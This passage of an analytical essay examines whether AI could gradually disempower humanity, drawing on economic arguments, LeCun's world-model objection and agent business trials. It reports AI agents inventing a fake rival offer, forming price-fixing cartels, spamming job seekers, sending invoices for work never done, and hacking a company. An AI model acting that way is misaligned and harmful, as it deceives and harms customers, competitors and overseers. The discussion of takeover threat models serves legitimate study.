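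Governments worry about falling behind rival states, and they want cheaper administration. Some will also prefer software, if they can control it, to officials who may take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. A ruler could call this a more reliable civil service, but everybody else would lose the officials who might have refused the ruler's orders.

People may face competition from AI well before any AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how language model use can disempower people, predicts that they will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If these teams outperform unassisted workers, but their work reflects values that the people on them wouldn't have expressed alone, the economy and culture could drift even while people still held every job. A newspaper could keep all its reporters and still gradually start to sound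 like the AI assistant they share. This drift requires no robots, and the people on these teams can catch many of the mistakes that an AI with poor foresight would make.

### Comfortable loss, then scarcity

Relative disempowerment could be pleasant. Labour's share of income would fall towards zero, but people could live on investments, government payments or a basic income while the economy boomed. More and more of the growth would come from machines building computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to people. Kulveit and colleagues compare the effect on culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, and ties between tribes are closer, but their cultures are marginal within modern states. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask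 AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says.

Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, and he thinks voters may feel better represented at first. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) similarly predicts that people will still vote while machines make the decisions that matter, but supports this only with a simulation.

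Absolute disempowerment could begin with AI companies outbidding people for land, energy and raw materials, which might make food expensive even if entertainment was nearly free. Businesses might stop maintaining supply chains that serve only human customers. The law might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI, and a government might come to treat its citizens mainly as a security risk.

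In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud put this stage much later, after the machine economy has doubled enough times to make some basic resource scarce again. He imagined a family living contentedly on an acre of land while others condemn them as selfish, because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual minds. He conceded that he could not rule out that people would keep collecting a small rent forever.

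His historical comparison, the decline of the English aristocracy, doesn't settle the matter either. It is a good precedent for losing influence but a poor one for losing the means to live. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to other people. As Duvenaud understands it, though, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms.

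### How repairs shift the burden

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can harm each other through the same connections that let them correct each other. The state can tax and regulate an economy that stops serving people, but an industry can also use its money to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues add that fixing a problem can move it elsewhere, which they call shifting the burden.

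Redistribution is their main example. Suppose AI does most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to give everyone an income, so people can pay their rent again. The government no longer needs its citizens' money, but they now depend on it for theirs. A town that loses a dispute with the government can no longer threaten to withhold its work or taxes. The government can threaten to withhold the town's income, and it has less reason than before to use that power well.

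Other repairs have similar drawbacks. If officials restrict harmful AI content, they gain influence over what everyone reads. If voters get more direct control over the government, a manipulative culture can do more damage through their votes. The repairs can still be worthwhile, but these drawbacks mean that a basic income protects people only if something other than their work keeps the government accountable.

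Duvenaud thinks a basic income would also set people against each other, because if the total is fixed, every group has a reason to argue that another group deserves less. Unemployed people would have more time to protest, and he expects governments to respond by restricting civil liberties, which would do less economic damage once the economy no longer depended on people moving about freely to work. He admits that people could instead campaign together for a larger payment to everyone.

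*Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, argues that this spiral starts with culture. People's values shape their politics, politics shapes regulation, and weak regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which changes people's values further. This order is plausible because AI can persuade people without physical skill, but the evidence is weaker. The paper treats it as proven that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections, but cites only a 2014 essay for this.

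### Oil states and the intelligence curse

*Rentier states*, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens' work, are a partial test of the participation constraint. Kulveit and colleagues write that people who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI profits could have the same effect in almost every country.

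Drago and Laine (2025) build a theory on this comparison in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would outperform people at most economically valuable work, would be more like oil than like earlier machines. It would take enormous capital to produce, a few companies and states would control it, and its owners could earn money without employing many people. The owners would then have little reason to pay for schools, wages or welfare. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than their wealth would suggest.

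The process starts in offices, where companies first hire fewer junior staff because AI can do the simplest tasks. Later they lay off the juniors they have, then the managers, until only the top executives remain. A few companies eventually replace those too. Drago and Laine call this "pyramid replacement". They are least sure about the last stage, because long-range planning, taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives ahead for years.

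Drago and Laine also differ from Kulveit and colleagues on who ends up in charge. They mostly fear power concentration, and they expect humans to control most of the wealth, at least for a while. At present, a rich investor who wants results has to find talented people and persuade them to help. With AGI, the investor could buy as many copies of a talented AI worker as the available computers could run, and people who started with only talent would have no way to get ahead.

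Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse was taking hold if governments came to depend on revenue from AI companies about as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil. Oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, taxes on all companies provided 11.5 percent in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The history of actual oil states only partly supports this theory. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe two decades of scholarship linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. But living conditions have differed greatly between countries with similar resource wealth. Drago and Laine themselves quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had slightly more than $8,000 a year in resource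 income per person between 1995 and 2014. Each country had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of rulers like Oman's to the threat of revolt. Norway escaped the curse in another way, because it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. Another study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Income that doesn't depend on citizens is therefore dangerous mainly where citizens have no other power over the government.

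*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI use by the "token" (the unit of text that a model processes), misses this variation. It lists Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths. The error doesn't undermine its practical advice that governments should pass such a tax while they still have a reason to care about their citizens.

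Drago and Laine doubt that AI states would follow Oman. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. They also expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolt much less threatening. Drones act physically, however, and one of their historical examples also involves physical force. Scarce bronze let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield, and power spread when iron, which was plentiful, armed many ordinary men. If that is the right precedent, people's political position depends on who fights as well as who does the office work.

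### Efficiency and autonomy

Most of these pressures work by offering people something they want. In March 2026, the AI researcher Richard Ngo explained more generally how people can lose power through good bargains. They gain efficiency but give up autonomy, by which he roughly means the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you. The gains in efficiency are easy to count and arrive soon, but the loss of autonomy may not show up until somebody tries to exploit it.

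Ngo gives free trade as one example. The United States got cheaper goods by moving manufacturing abroad, and now, he writes, even most of its military supply chains depend on Chinese production. Another example is a tax on the value of land, which many economists favour because it barely discourages production. A community centre that owns its building can survive on very little income. Under a land tax, it would owe as much as a shop on the same plot, so it would have to earn money or leave. He argues more generally that economists usually ask whether one more transaction makes people better off, while political power depends on what would happen in the worst case.

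Ngo also thinks economic ideas, such as paying AI systems to cooperate with people, have strongly shaped AI safety researchers' views on the future of AGI. He leaves most of the criticism to the reader, and concedes that economically minded forecasters correctly predicted how AI would spread through society. His reasoning about autonomy also applies to the wholesaler of building materials. The wholesaler saves money on each product line it hands to the pricing system. After five years, nobody on the sales team remembers how to set a price, and the software vendor triples its fee. The accounts showed savings every year until then. The pricing system didn't need to foresee any of this or understand what the company was giving up.

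Ngo doesn't present any of his examples as decisive, and some readers objected that economists have studied threats and commitments for decades. A country can also pay to keep a factory open, just as the wholesaler can pay two people to keep setting some prices by hand. So a loss of autonomy is avoidable if somebody notices it early and is willing to pay to prevent it.

His distinction also shows a weakness in using the labour share to measure people's influence. The share measures what workers earn while they work, but their bargaining power depends on what happens if they stop. Electricians might earn a tiny part of national income and still be able to shut down every data centre in the country.

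### Machines with an off switch

GideonF (2025) argues in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that humanity could permanently lose any meaningful influence over the state and direction of civilisation even if people could always turn AIs off. Four of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* mentored the project, so it develops their view rather than independently confirming it.

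Some of GideonF's paths begin with the people in charge keeping power for themselves or voluntarily handing it to AI. In others, laws lock an arrangement in, or AI changes culture so much that people no longer want what they once wanted. In the remaining paths, which are closest to structural risk, shutting the systems down costs too much, organisations that let people veto decisions lose to those that don't, or people never coordinate well enough to act together.

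A hospital could easily end up on the first of these structural paths. Its AI assigns beds, orders drugs and plans shifts. The director can switch it off at any time, but nobody has drawn up a shift plan by hand for six years, and patients would die while the staff learned to work without it. This is the dependence that Clarke described, and it isn't inevitable. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), independent backup systems, rehearsed transitions and staff who keep their skills would all make switching a system off less harmful.

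People can come to depend on an AI simply because it is useful enough to build their routines around. This dependence explains a long delay in regaining control better than it explains a permanent loss. In 2020, governments closed large parts of their economies because they thought the alternative was worse. A society that came to see its AI systems as a comparable danger might accept a terrible year to replace them, as long as it still had people who could run things afterwards.

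### What the machines must be able to do

Kulveit and colleagues say that "more competitive machine alternatives to humans in almost all societal functions" would drive people's loss of influence. These functions include economic labour, decision-making, art and companionship. The word "incremental" in the paper's subtitle means that AI improves in many small steps, without a sudden jump. In this scenario, AI still ends up better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. Jedlička notes that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

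The paper's economic argument also moves from cognitive work to work in general. The paper expects AI to differ from earlier machines because AI could compete with people across nearly all *cognitive* domains. But the 60 percent labour share includes pay for manual work, and the paper illustrates its forecast with a model in which the fraction of tasks that still need people falls to zero. Suppose a third of all pay went to manual workers. If AI took every other job and nothing else changed, the labour share would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent and stop there. The upheaval would be enormous, but the economy would still need millions of people.

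Drago and Laine are more open about the gap. They write that robotics looks further away than AGI, and that growth fast enough to fund a generous basic income will come only with general-purpose robots. Office workers could then spend a long period without jobs or the money to support them, while people still do the physical work. The intelligence curse would be incomplete during that period, because owners of AI would still need plumbers and power-line crews.

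The table sorts the main claims by whether they depend on machines that can do physical work. It assumes that AI can do the cognitive work well, which is a separate question.

| Claim | With cognitive replacement alone | What physical automation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Companies delegate pricing, hiring and investment | Possible, with people still in the warehouses | Nothing essential |
| AI shapes most culture | Possible through text, images, voices and companionship | Nothing essential |
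| Politicians and officials defer to AI | Possible for advice, drafting and administration | Nothing essential |
| Governments live on AI profits | Possible if office work alone earns enough | Much larger profits, and less need for other taxpayers |
| The labour share approaches zero | It could fall a long way, but manual workers would still earn wages | Replacement of the remaining workers |
| Strikes lose their force | In offices, but not in transport, power or repairs | Machines that can do the strikers' jobs |
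| Governments no longer need willing soldiers and police | AI could watch people and predict unrest, but officers would still make the arrests | Autonomous weapons and patrols |
| Machines crowd people out of land and energy | Data centres could raise prices, but people would build and maintain them | Expansion that continues without human consent |
| Supply chains for human needs disappear | Unlikely while the machine economy needs healthy workers | An economy that can do without them |

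The argument for relative disempowerment in culture and government therefore holds up fairly well against the physical version of the world-model objection. A parliament can become a front for its advisers even if every adviser is a program with no physical skill. The argument for absolute disempowerment mostly fails, because it depends on the loss of soldiers who can refuse orders, on competition for land and energy, and on an economy that no longer has to feed its workers. Kulveit and colleagues mention "increasingly capable autonomous military units" almost in passing, but much of their explanation of why people couldn't take power back depends on them.

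The predictive and coherence versions apply even to the rows that need no robots. An AI that invests a pension fund or drafts a tax code has to anticipate how people will respond, often years later, and handle cases that nobody planned for. Kulveit and colleagues assume, without separate argument, that AI will become good enough at this. The least capable AI is needed in the parts of their account where people stop learning a trade, grow fond of a chatbot or forget how to manage without a system. Mediocre software could bring these about, but those parts describe how people become dependent and give much less explanation of why they would stay dependent after the software had failed them badly.

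Duvenaud told Wiblin he thinks society will most likely go only part of the way towards gradual disempowerment before either people fail to align a powerful AI or a much faster takeover happens.

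## The case that AI without a world model cannot fill these roles

Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become good enough to replace managers, officials and political advisers. The world-model objection is a reason to doubt this. If those jobs consist mainly of predicting the consequences of decisions, and AI can't do that, organisations that give the jobs to AI will get bad results and return the jobs to people. People would keep their influence because nothing else could do the work.

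### Advising a city council

Suppose a city council is considering a limit on rent increases and asks an AI adviser what would happen. Some landlords would sell, others would switch to holiday lets, and tenants who had planned to move would stay. A court might strike down part of the law. Before starting anything new, builders would try to guess what the court and the next council will do. The adviser has to predict how thousands of people will respond to the limit and to each other. It has learned from many essays on rent control, but none about this law in this city.

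The AI adviser could still write a good memo, because summarising the existing law and listing the usual arguments are tasks with thousands of precedents. But the council needs an experienced official mostly for the part of the work that has no precedent. According to the objection, the adviser can only recombine fragments of other people's reasoning in that part.

LeCun talks more about robots and factories than about councils, but his general argument applies to both. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss three limits of language models in *Learning Abstractions*. The first is that they learn to predict every detail of their input. This works for text because the number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and LeCun expects similar trouble with any continuous, noisy data. Scientists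 get round the problem by ignoring what they can't predict. The gas law, for instance, relates pressure to temperature without tracking individual molecules.

The second limit is planning. LeCun argues that a pure language model can't compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one, so developers have to train it for every situation it may face. Some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best, which he considers a very primitive kind of search.

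The last problem is cost. Developers can pay experts to correct a model's answers to common questions, but there are always rarer questions that nobody prepared for. When one comes up, a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid". This is the coherence version of the objection, while the limit on planning is the predictive version. The trouble with noisy data supports the physical version, but noise is not unique to physical data, since sales figures and opinion polls are noisy too.

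At a panel in Seoul in October, LeCun said that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" has to predict the consequences of its own actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He asked how anyone could otherwise be sure that it would act safely or finish the task. Because this requirement covers more than robots, it would also apply to the council's adviser, which acts only through documents.

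### From robots to offices

LeCun's main evidence is still that there are no fully self-driving ("level five") cars or domestic robots, even though a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He also argues that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in all the text on the internet. The Next Web reports his estimate of that text as about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read.

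This is good evidence that text alone doesn't teach a machine to drive or tidy a kitchen. It is much weaker evidence that text can't teach a machine to advise the council. A four-year-old has seen almost nothing about landlords, courts or building permits, while the internet contains a great deal of text about all of them. Someone predicting the effects of a rent limit would learn more from a few hundred megabytes of housing records than from a lifetime of watching how physical objects move.

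LeCun's account of science also counts against requiring a physical model for social tasks. He notes that quantum field theory could in principle describe a conversation, but psychology is far more practical. Each science works at its own level, from particles through cells to societies. A higher level leaves out detail, so it can predict further ahead. He adds that the AI models that work well for proteins are specialised, which suggests that a machine can predict well at one level without understanding the others.

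LeCun wants future systems to have a hierarchy in which detailed short-term predictions support more abstract long-term ones. A defender of the physical version could use this to argue that reasoning about landlords depends on bodily experience. But LeCun is proposing a way to build a good predictor, which doesn't show that a predictor of rents built another way must fail. The only way to find out is to test AI on social and economic tasks.

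### What LeCun concedes

LeCun grants that current AI is very good at coding and mathematics. Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* that he acknowledges it can prove theorems and pass professional exams. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: AI domination of humanity is science fiction") that he thinks AI otherwise does little more than repeat what people already know. Much office work applies existing knowledge to new cases, so many jobs are exposed to AI even if he is right.

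LeCun also expects the limits to be temporary. He says there is "no question" that machines will one day match human intelligence in every domain, and his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build the missing world model. Its approach, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, trains one network to produce an abstract description of a scene and another to predict how that description will change. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) puts the company's funding at over $1 billion, so he has a financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end. He told the Brown audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. That would be a significant delay for someone who fears a takeover in 2028, but it matters less to accounts of gradual loss,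 because the loss can take decades and doesn't depend on any particular design of AI.

LeCun's confidence about safety is mostly confidence that AI won't seize power. He told Fortune that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Although the headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, the article uses the phrase for his view of recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun blames leaky test environments and poor oversight, and says the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do. This may be a fair account of the hack, but it gives little reason for confidence about gradual loss of control, which can also happen while systems do exactly what people ask.

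LeCun's remarks in Seoul fit the gradual accounts even better. According to 박's report, he argued that a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI develops gradually in many separate fields. Kulveit and colleagues start from the same premise. LeCun added that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that fine-tuning never covers the long tail of unexpected questions.

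LeCun comes closest to discussing human control when he talks about science. He expects AI systems to work like a team of research assistants, perhaps better than their human boss at solving individual problems, while people go on deciding what they should work on. But he also says that a research manager who wants breakthroughs should hire the best people, point them in a good direction and get out of the way. Manyika asked whether this would apply to AI. LeCun answered that it would only if researchers had already found all the main ideas, which he doesn't believe. So he expects people to stay in charge partly because AI still lacks something, and that reason would no longer hold if AI gained it.

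At Brown, LeCun warned about agents that lack a world model. He said companies are selling agents that act in the world, but almost none of these agents can predict the outcome of their actions, so "it might be dangerous". An agent like this is unlikely to outmanoeuvre a government, but it could do a lot of damage in a job that someone had given it. LeCun's argument implies that people would be unwise to give it the job, but not whether they would do so anyway.

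### Orbits without gravity

The best experimental support for the coherence version comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether a system that predicts a sequence well has also learned what produces it. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be, but Isaac Newton's laws explained why and could be used to answer questions that Kepler's couldn't. The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It then predicted positions almost perfectly in solar systems that were not in its training data, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

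Vafa and colleagues next trained the same model to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model that had learned this law from the orbits should need few examples to apply it, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and ignored distance. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

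The general method, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines how a model extrapolates from a small amount of new data. In the simplest case, they train it on made-up yes-or-no labels that depend only on the true state of the world, then compare its answers for pairs of inputs. If φ(x) is the state behind input x and m(x) is the model's answer, the two scores are:

- R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)), the chance that it gives the same answer when the state is the same
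- D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)), the chance that it gives different answers when the states differ

They applied this to the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. After training on 20 million games, the models' top choice was a legal move about 90 percent of the time. Yet the transformer scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB, while a copy not trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843. The models tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues had one of the models reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still got the list of legal moves right.

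An AI adviser could fail in the same way. A tax office might have a model that forecasts next month's receipts almost perfectly, because next month usually resembles this one. If a minister used it to estimate how much a new tax on empty homes would raise, the estimate might rest on a rule that had worked for monthly receipts but had nothing to do with how owners behave. The minister would be more likely to trust the estimate because of the model's excellent record, even though that record would not make it more accurate.

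The coherence version therefore still stands, and this result gives it a precise meaning. The result gives less support to the predictive version, since the model predicted orbits very well and failed only when the question changed. The orbit model is also limited evidence about modern chatbots, because it was tiny, with 109 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and learned only from coordinates. Vafa and colleagues also needed domains with a known true state, and neither a market nor an electorate has one. No economist has a law of rents as reliable as Newton's law of gravitation, and human officials also rely on rules of thumb that fail when conditions change. To displace them, an AI needs only a patchwork of rules that works better than theirs, or nearly as well at lower cost.

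### Predicting people and changing their minds

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues tested whether a language model can predict what people will do. They took an open model and trained it further on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than psychologists' own models did. It kept some of its accuracy when the researchers changed a task's cover story or structure.

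Centaur's performance is evidence against the view that a system trained on text can't model human behaviour. It also weakens the claim that a world model requires physical experience, since Centaur had never handled an object. But it doesn't show that AI could foresee what a new law would do over five years. Participants in the experiments chose between options that an experimenter had laid out, usually with a result a moment later, whereas landlords responding to a law invent their own options and watch each other.

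Persuasion matters more to the accounts of gradual loss because voters are supposed to be a check on everything else. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video advertisements in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the shift among opposition voters was about 10 points. The participants had volunteered to talk, and a campaign would find it much harder to get millions of uninterested people to do the same.

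*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people to find the source of this influence. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual had much less effect. The models persuaded people by supplying a lot of relevant information quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

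So a chatbot can change people's minds without having much of a model of them. It needs a large stock of arguments and a way to learn which kinds work, much like the trial and error in Christiano's example of Bob and Alice. The predictive version of the argument barely applies here, because persuasion takes minutes and the chatbot doesn't have to foresee what the winner will do in office. It still applies to political advice, since a party could win an election with an AI's help and then find that the same AI can't advise it on how to keep public services running.

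### Vending machines

Christiano's and Critch's stories need AI that can run organisations. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has been running small-scale trials of this since 2024. In its first simulation of a vending machine business, models could barely connect one action to the next. One of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* ("Why Andon Labs released Pion"; technews, 2026) recounts this simulation and the company's later experiments.

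AI agents also struggled at first to run real shops. In Project Vend, which IntuitionLabs dates to mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The early agent gave goods away, turned down good deals and hallucinated that it had a body. Another agent ran a newsroom kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters had talked it into giving away its entire stock. An agent that can't tell a customer from a prankster has a poor model of people. But according to technews, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025.

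Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder simulation. A model starts with $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, reliable partners go out of business, and customers demand refunds. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had achieved an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 had achieved $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

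*Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000. GPT-6 Astra earns about a quarter of that. At the current linear rate, the best model would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 from good play rather than by observing people, and a real shopkeeper might earn much less.

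The results count against one common reading of the coherence version, that AI loses track of what it is doing over a long task. The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. They also have to deal with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries, though the designers chose which kinds of surprise to include. The results are still consistent with a weaker form of the predictive version. These models evidently predict well enough to multiply their money about thirtyfold, but they still miss most of the available profit.

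Competition requires a model of other minds, or at least of other agents. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which three models ran rival vending machines on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 wrote of getting a competitor into "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also invented a cheaper rival offer to pressure a supplier. In other Andon Labs business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

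To plan to make a rival dependent, an AI must be able to predict, at least roughly, what the rival will do when it has no other supplier. The AI needs to know nothing about the physical world except that stock runs out. The scheme is also a modest form of influence-seeking, which the predictive version of the argument was supposed to rule out. But the rivals were other AI models in a simulation, and a human competitor with legal advice might have been harder to trap.

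### Real customers

AI agents have done much worse at starting businesses in the real world. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and spent almost $3,200, mostly on running the models. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

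An agent with a decent grasp of consequences would have known that people report invoices from strangers rather than pay them. This is the predictive failure LeCun described at Brown. It also illustrates his warning, since a useless business can still bother thousands of people. The company voided the invoices at once.

Andon Labs ran a more careful trial at the end of November. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and had 77 hours to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, email, a website and the ability to create more agents, but no human help. The agents couldn't contact strangers uninvited, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get from a chatbot. The table is based on the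 results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by selling nothing and spending little. It had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable plan. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) ("AI opens 15 real companies: 77 hours, 12 orders, none profitable") relays Andon Labs' view that this conclusion owed more to pessimism than to data. It was still correct in the sense that every business that tried harder than Astra's lowest-spending one lost more. Together, the 15 businesses took in $698.

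Three days is a very short time to start a company, and most people given $1,000 and the same rules would probably lose money too, though neither trial included people for comparison. The contrast with the simulation is still informative. Simulated customers buy according to the season, the weather, the day of the week and the price, so a model that keeps experimenting can learn what they want. Real strangers may not want the product at all, and an agent that gets no response for 77 hours learns very little about why. LeCun's point about noisy data applies here, even though these businesses didn't require an agent to handle physical objects.

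The implications of the results for displacement are less clear. The wholesaler of building materials already has customers, suppliers and years of sales records, so running its pricing is much more like managing a vending machine than inventing a company over a long weekend. If AI is good at the first and bad at the second, it could take over much of existing management while people still start new firms. However, Andon Labs' own shops suggest that even established premises are hard for AI to run. Its agents have run a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm since April 2026, and technews reports that both lose money, with high rents and human staff to pay. The company says the agents have improved with each new model and expects both businesses to become profitable.

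The objection is therefore strongest where a decision is new, its effects take years and other people adapt to it, as with limiting rents, reorganising a health service or negotiating a treaty. Developers will find it hard to train AI for such work because feedback is slow. An AI running a vending machine can be judged on each day's takings, but it may be ten years before anyone knows whether a housing law worked. The same delay makes it hard for voters to tell that the council's adviser was wrong.

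## The case that aligned AI or public resistance would prevent it

Some critics of the gradual accounts accept that AI will become good enough to run companies and advise councils, but doubt that people would lose control as a result. They argue that people would own the machines, vote to tax them, revolt, or have decades to adapt. These objections don't depend on AI lacking a world model, so an account of gradual loss could be wrong even if LeCun's objection fails.

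### Who gets the income

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose economic influence when they stop earning wages. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks this overlooks where the money goes instead. Suppose the wholesaler of building materials replaces its whole staff with software and robots. The money it spent on wages becomes profit for its shareholders, who are people. If the same thing happens everywhere, people still receive all of the national income, although far fewer of them receive it. They can keep their share without understanding the new economy, because they can get AI to invest for them.

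AI systems might also earn money, but Davidson doubts that they would keep much. Software is easy to copy, so people will keep making copies as long as each one earns more than its computing power costs. Competition between the copies then pushes their pay down to that cost, leaving nothing to save. If AI did earn more, governments could tax it at over 50 percent and give the money to people. One commenter replied that by this reasoning companies could never grow, since competition should hold their revenue down to their costs too. In practice, some companies get ahead through economies of scale and stay ahead. Davidson accepted that AI's pay wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of computing, but he thought it might come close.

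Kulveit replied in the comments that owning capital is a weaker protection than it looks. Citing the AI researcher Beren Millidge, he wrote that it is hard to own a slice of everything while new technology is transforming the economy, a problem the English aristocrats in Duvenaud's example had. People can also own an income on paper without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the proceeds, but now he has almost no say.

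A reply on Kulveit's behalf added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That began to change in 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Was this the AI election?* that the company's revenue for the first half of the year was over 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and most people couldn't buy shares during that growth. But another commenter pointed out that the same rules keep AI systems from investing. The rules help explain why well-connected investors would pull ahead of everyone else, which Davidson already expects, but not why machines would pull ahead of people.

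Kulveit's point about property rights is harder to answer. Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since all property already depends on it. The reply was that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension might, and without wages everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

### Can voters keep the state on their side?

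The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib think democracies would protect people. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industry was pushing wages down and concentrating capital, but didn't foresee the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib argue that if AI took most people's jobs, almost all voters would demand redistribution to avoid starving. If ordinary people then had most of the spending power, companies would still make what people want to buy, even if machines did the work.

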